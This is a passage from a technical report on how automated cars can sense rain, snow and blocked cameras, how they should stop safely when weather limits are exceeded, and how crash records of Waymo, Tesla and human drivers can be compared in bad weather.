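A car can check the weather with the sensors it already has instead of relying on weather data. In a draft list of weather effects, Jones and colleagues suggest that radar and lidar could measure how dense the rain is, and that temperature sensors could indicate a risk of ice. They list no onboard method for wind or humidity.

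Karlsson and colleagues developed the method described earlier for estimating the rain rate from false lidar points. Their software takes the points in a 10 m box around the lidar and removes those that belong to known objects, leaving mostly returns from raindrops. It then counts the remaining points and calculates their average strength and distance and how tightly they cluster. It uses the average and variation of these values over 5 to 15 seconds to estimate the rain rate and the chance that the estimate is wrong.

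The typical error of 2.4 mm/h comes from data that the team also used to train the software. On recordings held back from training, the error was 3.6 mm/h. That test was still fairly easy, because the held-back recordings came from the middle of the same test runs.

Averaging over a longer time reduced the error on the training data but not on the held-back data, where the error rose from 3.1 mm/h with 5 seconds of data to 3.6 mm/h with 15 seconds. A longer average also responds more slowly. At 100 km/h, a car covers more than 400 m in 15 seconds, twice the length of the worst stretch in the simulated pixel.

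The most worrying result came from a parked car with a larger, 20 m box. The error rose from 1.9 mm/h on the training data to 6.1 mm/h on the held-back data, yet the software rated every held-back estimate as reliable. A car relying on this rating would have had no warning that its estimates had become less accurate.

The instrument that supplied the reference rain rates may also have been inaccurate. Karlsson and colleagues cite a finding that similar instruments overstate rain rates by 19 to 37%, and software trained on such readings would reproduce the same error. The software needs retraining for each type of lidar. The team had not yet tested it in natural rain, where wind and other traffic could change the pattern of lidar points.

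### Measuring visibility instead of rain

A car doesn't need to know the rain rate if it can measure how far its sensors can see. Courcelle and colleagues did this for lidar in snow. Their software divides the area around the car into small cells and counts how many laser beams stop in each cell and how many pass through it. If *h* beams stop and *m* pass through, the density of the snow is

λ = ln(1 + *h*/*m*) / *A*

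where *A* is the area around each lidar point in which the snowflake could have been. The distance at which half the beams still get past the snow is then

*V* = √(1.39 / (λα))

where λ is now the average density near the car and α is the angle by which the beam widens, in radians. The software can update this distance continuously, using about one second of data at a time.

The calculation uses only snow within 5 m of the car and assumes that the snow farther away is equally dense. It could therefore miss a cloud of powder behind a truck 30 m ahead until the car was almost inside it.

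Courcelle and colleagues also compared visibility with errors in the car's estimate of its own motion and found no clear relationship. The software often worked well even when half the beams could not get past 8 m, because nearby buildings provided enough data. Accurate weather measurements may therefore not be enough to determine how well a car's software is working.

### Detecting a blocked camera

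A drop or a patch of dirt on a camera's window stays in the same part of the image while the road moves past. Software can look for such patches and for a general loss of sharpness. It can also compare sensors. If the radar is tracking a truck 40 m ahead and the camera detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong.

Each check can fail. When the car waits at a traffic light, the background doesn't move either. A thin film of water can blur an image much as fog does, although a wiper would remove only the film. Comparing sensors doesn't help if the storm has hidden the truck from all of them.

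The Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed show that a car on the road can miss such a problem or warn the driver too late.

An assessor should ask how often the check misses a blocked camera and how often it reports a clear one as blocked. Even a low rate of false alarms can be too high. If a check runs once a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 runs, a taxi that drives ten hours a day will have three or four a day. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove most of these if they were independent, but it would also delay the response to a real blockage.

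### Fixed limits against self-monitoring

Smith and colleagues built the Cardington testbed partly to find out whether developers could set safe limits in terms of the weather. They found no one-to-one relationship between weather values and sensor performance. They concluded that a car relying only on weather data would at first need very conservative limits, and that a car able to monitor how well its sensors are working might be able to drive in a wider range of conditions.

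Both approaches can be tested with their results. The first three rows of the table come from 20 October 2022, and the last is hypothetical. The middle column assumes that the limit is 50 mm/h and that the rain rate is known exactly.

| Situation | Limit of 50 mm/h | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Downpour of 112 mm/h | Correctly stops the car from driving | Weaker radar and lidar echoes could reveal the problem, but the number of lidar points rises |
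| Rain below 7 mm/h, with drops on the camera's window | Allows driving despite poor images | A check of sharpness could detect the drops |
| Rain has stopped but the sensors are still wet | Allows driving | Weaker echoes could reveal the problem |
| Dry road, with a downpour 2 km ahead | A weather map could give a warning | Gives no warning |

Self-monitoring does better in the second and third situations, which a rain limit would miss even with perfect weather data. But the table makes self-monitoring look better than it would be on the road, because the researchers knew how strong each target's echo was in dry weather, while a car constantly meets objects it has never measured. A weak echo could come from a wet radar cover or from a pedestrian who reflects little. To tell the difference, the car needs an object whose dry-weather echo it already knows, such as a road sign with its echo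 stored in the car's map.

Even a specialised instrument did not cleanly separate these causes. The testbed's 77 gigahertz link was built to measure losses in the air, but it recorded much larger losses than the raindrops could explain and took longer to recover than the car radar, probably because water remained on its protective boxes.

Smith and colleagues also warn that self-monitoring software needs training data from a wide variety of weather, ideally with weather measurements included. Few driving datasets have such measurements, so a developer would probably have to collect much of this data itself.

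Weather data is better for deciding whether a car should set out, or when it should leave a fast road ahead of a storm. Self-monitoring is better for detecting a wet camera and helping the planner choose a speed. If the car always follows the stricter of the two, an error in one is less likely to be dangerous, though the car will stop more often than necessary. A developer who wants to use self-monitoring to relax a weather limit needs stronger evidence, because the limit would no longer protect the car if self-monitoring missed a fault.

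### From an exceeded limit to a safe stop

When a car detects that it may have crossed a limit, it should slow down gently at once, even before the crossing is confirmed. Slowing down does little harm if the warning is false, and it gives the car time to check. Stopping is more drastic, because a 200 m stretch of rain may be over in seconds, and stopping on a fast road could be more dangerous than driving through the rain slowly.

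If the conditions persist, a level 3 system asks the person to take over and has to keep control until they do. The request must come early because the person may have been looking away and will have to drive in heavy rain. If nobody responds, the car has to stop by itself.

A level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. The terms for this step vary. A May 2026 amendment to the UN draft, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

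A car that has to stop may take a while to reach a safe place. In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 100 km/h and needs 15 seconds of data to estimate the rain. For simplicity, it starts slowing down only after the estimate is complete. The nearest lay-by is 1 km beyond the point where it finishes slowing down.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the rain exceeds the limit | 15 s | 417 m |
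| Slow gently to 60 km/h | 7 s | 165 m |
| Drive to the lay-by | 60 s | 1,000 m |
| Total | 82 s | About 1.6 km |

For those 82 seconds, the car is driving in conditions beyond its limit, so the limit has to be well below the point at which the sensors fail. In the pixel example, uniform rain of 50 mm/h used up 8.88 of the 9 dB the radar could tolerate, leaving almost no reserve for reaching a lay-by. Slowing down immediately would help, because a slower car needs less range.

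The car also needs a rule for setting off again. If it stopped at 27 mm/h and restarted at 26, it could stop and start repeatedly in the same shower. The Waymo that kept pulling over in San Francisco shows how disruptive this can be, whatever the cause was. A better rule might require the rain to stay below 20 mm/h for several minutes and every sensor to pass its checks, since sensor windows can stay wet after the rain eases.

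Storms can also cut off the weather data by disrupting power or mobile networks. If the car kept using the last value it received, it could drive into a downpour while still using a reading of 5 mm/h. Once the data is old, the car should treat the weather as unknown and rely on its own sensors, with a lower speed and a stricter limit.

An assessor can test these steps on a dry track by sending the car false weather data, cutting off the data or spraying water on a camera while the car is moving. The assessor should record the time and distance each step takes, and repeat the test with the nearest lay-by blocked.

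## Comparing crash records in bad weather

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. To compare automated vehicles with human drivers in rain, an assessor needs the number of crashes in rain and the miles driven in rain for each group. Police and companies usually record the weather at a crash, but hardly anyone records it for miles driven without a crash.

### How much weather raises the risk for people

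When researchers don't have mileage figures for each type of weather, they compare crashes in wet periods with crashes in dry ones. Jaroszweski (2014) describes the usual measure, the relative accident rate, as the number of crashes during rain divided by the number in normal conditions. In the matched-pairs method, a researcher might compare a rainy Tuesday morning with a dry one a week later, when traffic should be similar. Many such studies treat a whole city as wet or dry, although a shower may cover only part of it.

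In *Precipitation and Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes*, Stevens, Schreck and colleagues (2019) studied all 125,012 fatal crashes on public roads in the 48 contiguous US states from 2006 to 2011 in which police had not noted alcohol or other drugs. They used weather radar to check whether rain or snow was falling within about 1 km and five minutes of each crash. They also calculated how often rain or snow fell at the same place in that month and at that hour of the day.

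Rain or snow was falling during 7.7% of the fatal crashes but only 5.8% of the time, so a fatal crash was 34% more likely during precipitation. The risk was 29% higher in light precipitation (below 2.5 mm/h) and about two and a half times as high in heavy precipitation (above 7.6 mm/h). Rain test facilities often produce 50 mm/h, so the heavy category includes a lot of rain that is mild by their standards, and the risk in a cloudburst may be higher still.

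These figures describe the risk per hour and don't account for fewer people driving in bad weather. The US Federal Highway Administration's page *Road Weather Management Program* reports that freeway traffic is 14% lower in heavy rain. If that held on all roads, the risk per mile in heavy precipitation would be about 2.9 times normal instead of 2.5.

Snow seems to be worse than rain. Stevens and colleagues could not reliably separate the two, but they found that precipitation raised crash risk more in winter, especially in snowy regions. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, cites a Finnish study in which crash risk was more than twice the average in snow, almost one and a half times the average in sleet, and barely above average in rain. The Finnish baseline is average weather, while the American one is weather without precipitation, which may explain a little of the difference between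 their results for rain.

Fog is harder to study this way because weather radar mostly misses it, but police counts of crashes in fog are available, such as those for rural Texas in TxDOT's *Weather Conditions for Crashes 2025* (2026).

| Weather | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Share that were fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or cloudy | 132,491 | 1,553 | 1.2% |
| Rain | 12,143 | 94 | 0.8% |
| Fog | 1,422 | 32 | 2.3% |
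| Snow | 554 | 2 | 0.4% |

A crash in fog was about twice as likely to be fatal as one in clear or cloudy weather. Darkness and fast traffic may explain part of the difference, because fog often forms at night and in the early morning. The table can't show whether people crash more often in fog, since nobody counted the miles they drove in it.

### Sight, grip and speed

When rain stops, drivers can see well again long before the road dries. Stevens and colleagues counted only precipitation falling at about the time of the crash, yet their overall result was in line with studies that used longer periods. They conclude that much of the added risk lasts only as long as the rain does, and cite earlier work in which the risk dropped significantly as soon as the rain stopped. This suggests that poor visibility matters more than poor grip in ordinary rain, although the deepest water also drains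 away soon after a shower. Snow and ice, by contrast, can keep a road slippery for days.

Drivers could offset both problems by slowing down enough. According to FHWA, average freeway speeds fall by 3 to 16% in heavy rain, 10 to 12% in low visibility and 5 to 40% in heavy snow.

A person who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking needs about 91 m to stop from 100 km/h on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, according to the stopping-distance formula used earlier. The table shows how much slower the person must drive to stop within the same distance on other surfaces.

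| Surface | Friction | Slowdown needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wet, good grip | 0.7 | 5% |
| Wet, poor grip | 0.4 | 23% |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 42% |

The usual slowdown in heavy rain can therefore be enough on a wet road with good grip, but not on a slippery one. A driver who also can't see 91 m ahead has to slow down further.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo publishes the largest comparison between driverless cars and people. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent. The comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas and leaves out freeways.

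The human crash figure comes from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo raises it to allow for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It makes no separate adjustment for weather. It argues that comparing its cars with human drivers in the same places implicitly accounts for many driving conditions, and adds that none of its current cities gets much snow.

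This matches the local climate, but it can't show whether Waymo's cars and human drivers were on the road during the same storms. Waymo says it can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage is an annual average. Adjusting for rain isn't possible for the same reason.

Waymo breaks its results down by city, severity and type of crash, but not by weather. The city figures are a poor substitute for weather data. Phoenix and Los Angeles, which are both dry, supplied 59% of the miles. Atlanta is much rainier, and Waymo's injury crash rate there was 87% below the human rate. But that figure is based on about seven crashes in 8.6 million miles, and the cars presumably drove most of those miles in dry weather.

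Anyone can download Waymo's list of crashes, with dates and locations, and look up the weather for each. But Waymo publishes its mileage as a total for each place, so an outsider can't calculate a crash rate in rain. In an article about its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) wrote that meaningful comparisons between automated systems should account for weather and hours of operation.

### Two crashes on wet roads

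The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study used the crash reports that NHTSA has required from operators since 2021. These include many scrapes that a human driver would not report, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes with level 4 automation in operation, 159 met or might have met that standard. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of the 159.

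Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

Two of the 64 crashes, or 3.1%, were on wet roads, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that these shares don't show who is more likely to crash on a wet road. With only two wet-road crashes in the sample, the long-run share could also plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%.

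The missing wet-road mileage matters even more. If people drove 5% of their miles on wet roads, they would have had about 4 crashes per million wet miles. If Waymo's cars also drove 5%, their rate would have been 0.8, a fifth of the human rate. But if they drove only 1% because they were parked during much of the rain, it would have been 4, the same as for people.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, report a result that seems to favour automated vehicles in rain. They matched each of 548 Californian crashes of level 4 vehicles with five crashes of human-driven vehicles by type of road, location, day of the week and time of day. The odds ratio for rain was 0.335 (95% confidence interval 0.195 to 0.577). They interpret this to mean that automated vehicles are less likely than human-driven ones to crash in rain, and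 suggest radar as a reason.

However, the study compares crashes with crashes and has no mileage by weather. Leaving aside the model's other adjustments, the odds ratio is

*OR* = (*E*ₐ / *E*ₕ) × (*r*ₐ / *r*ₕ)

where *E* is the miles driven in rain divided by the miles driven in other weather, *r* is the crash rate in rain divided by the rate in other weather, and the subscripts stand for automated and human. A ratio of about a third could mean that rain raises the risk much less for automated vehicles. It could equally mean that rain affects both alike and the automated vehicles drove about a third as much in it. Companies that were testing their cars could choose when to send them out, so the second explanation is a serious possibility.

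The definition of "automated" also affects the result. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's full data, rain was present in 11% of automated crashes and 5% of human ones. Nearly half of those 2,100 automated crashes involved driver assistance, and the share in rain was about 14 percentage points higher for driver assistance than for level 4. That implies rain was present in roughly 18% of driver-assistance crashes and 4 to 5% of level 4 crashes, and the level 4 share is much the same as for human drivers. Some of the level 4 vehicles were under manual control when they crashed.

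Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar problem in NHTSA's files, which yielded 2,450 separate crashes from 2021 to 2026. Waymo lists a driverless car's operator as "none", while Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, listed a remote operator. For 2021 to 2024, counting only "none" gives 456 driverless crashes, all but one of them Waymo's, while including remote operators gives 576.

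Jang compared types of crash but did not analyse weather. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless-car crashes than of crashes of human-driven cars. These include cars sliding off wet roads, but also many cars leaving dry ones, so the result is at most weak evidence that driverless cars handle poor grip well.

### When a fleet stays off the road

Operators sometimes withdraw their cars before or during storms, as Waymo did in November 2026. An example with invented figures shows how this affects a comparison. People drive 100 million miles, 2 million of them in the worst storms. They have 3 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 12 in the storms. The automated fleet has 1 crash per million miles in ordinary weather and would have 20 in the storms if its operator didn't take it off the road.

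| | Crashes in ordinary weather | Crashes in the worst storms | Overall rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 294 | 24 | 3.18 |
| Fleet, withdrawn in storms | 98 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fleet, if it had kept driving | 98 | 40 | 1.38 |

The published figures would correctly show a crash rate 69% below the human one, even though the fleet would be more dangerous than human drivers in the storms. If the cars had kept driving through the storms, their overall rate would still have been 57% lower than the human one, because storms account for so few of the miles. An overall rate can therefore look excellent regardless of how the cars perform in the worst weather.

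The example also shows that withdrawal explains little of the overall advantage. In ordinary weather, the fleet's rate is 67% lower than the human rate, almost the same as the published 69%. The IIHS figures allow a rough check on real data. Removing every wet-road crash from the human record, while keeping all the human miles, would lower the human rate from 4.06 to 3.86 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would still be 67% lower, so staying out of the rain can't account for a difference that large.

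Keeping vehicles off the road in bad weather is also a safety measure, and most human drivers don't take it. *Weather-Related Crash Risk Forecasting* (2026) cites studies in which most people did not treat bad weather as a reason to stay at home unless it severely hindered travel. FHWA's traffic figures for rain are consistent with this, but in heavy snow freeway traffic falls by 30 to 44%, so many people do stay off the road then. When measuring how many crashes a fleet causes in a year, it's fair to credit the fleet for the storms it avoided.

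How much credit the operator deserves depends on what its passengers do instead. If human drivers carried them for half of the 2 million storm miles in the example, about 12 crashes would result, all of them counted in the human record. The missing storm rate is the relevant one for a car that is already on the road when a sudden shower arrives.

### Tesla's supervised system

Because a driver supervises Tesla's Full Self-Driving, its crash record measures the software and the driver together. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that supervised systems have their own risks, because monitoring them is monotonous and many drivers trust them too much. A good record in fog could be due to the driver, so it would not show that the car could drive in fog unsupervised.

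NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility, and later identified nine. The alleged defect is in the software meant to detect degraded cameras, which Tesla introduced when it began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had received it.

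Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes there may be others, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for crashes with the system switched on.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, though it had not yet found a defect. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage.

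Nine crashes are enough to reveal a possible fault, but they don't give a crash rate, because NHTSA's documents don't include the miles driven with the system on in poor visibility. *SAVeD* (2025), a collection of crash and near-miss videos from social media, found that cars with driver assistance were more often responsible for their crashes in rain, in snow and on wet or icy roads, and most often when it was raining on a slippery, unlit road at night. These videos can't provide a crash rate either, because people choose which ones to post and the collection leaves out uneventful drives.

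### What a fair comparison would need

American operators must report crashes but not miles driven. Teoh and colleagues recommend mandatory mileage reports by month, location and type of operation, with remote control and remote assistance listed separately. Monthly totals are too coarse for studying weather, because a shower can pass in minutes. A driverless car already logs its position continuously, so an operator could match each mile with weather radar, much as Stevens and colleagues did for crashes, and publish the miles driven in each range of rainfall intensity. Researchers would need the same mileage data for human drivers, perhaps from traffic counters or cars that transmit their position.

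Crash records should separate falling rain from wet roads, since rain mainly affects visibility and a wet road mainly affects grip. They should also list the hours when an operator suspended its service, so that readers can see which storms are missing. For any rain rate, they should state the area and averaging time, as a weather limit should.

The records for automated and human-driven vehicles also have to count the same kinds of crashes. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so a drop in reported minor crashes after that date may reflect the new rule. Towing is a poor measure of severity because operators often collect an automated car that can't continue, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. For supervised systems, the records would have to include the miles driven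 with the system on and whether the driver took over before the crash.

Even with perfect records, the evidence would build up slowly. If heavy rain raises the rate of injury crashes as much as it raises the rate of fatal ones, human drivers have about 9 injury crashes per million miles in heavy rain. A fleet with half that rate would have to drive about 1.8 million miles in heavy rain, with eight injury crashes over that distance, to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. If heavy rain made up 0.5% of its driving, the fleet would have to drive about 360 million miles in total, more than Waymo had driven by June 2026.
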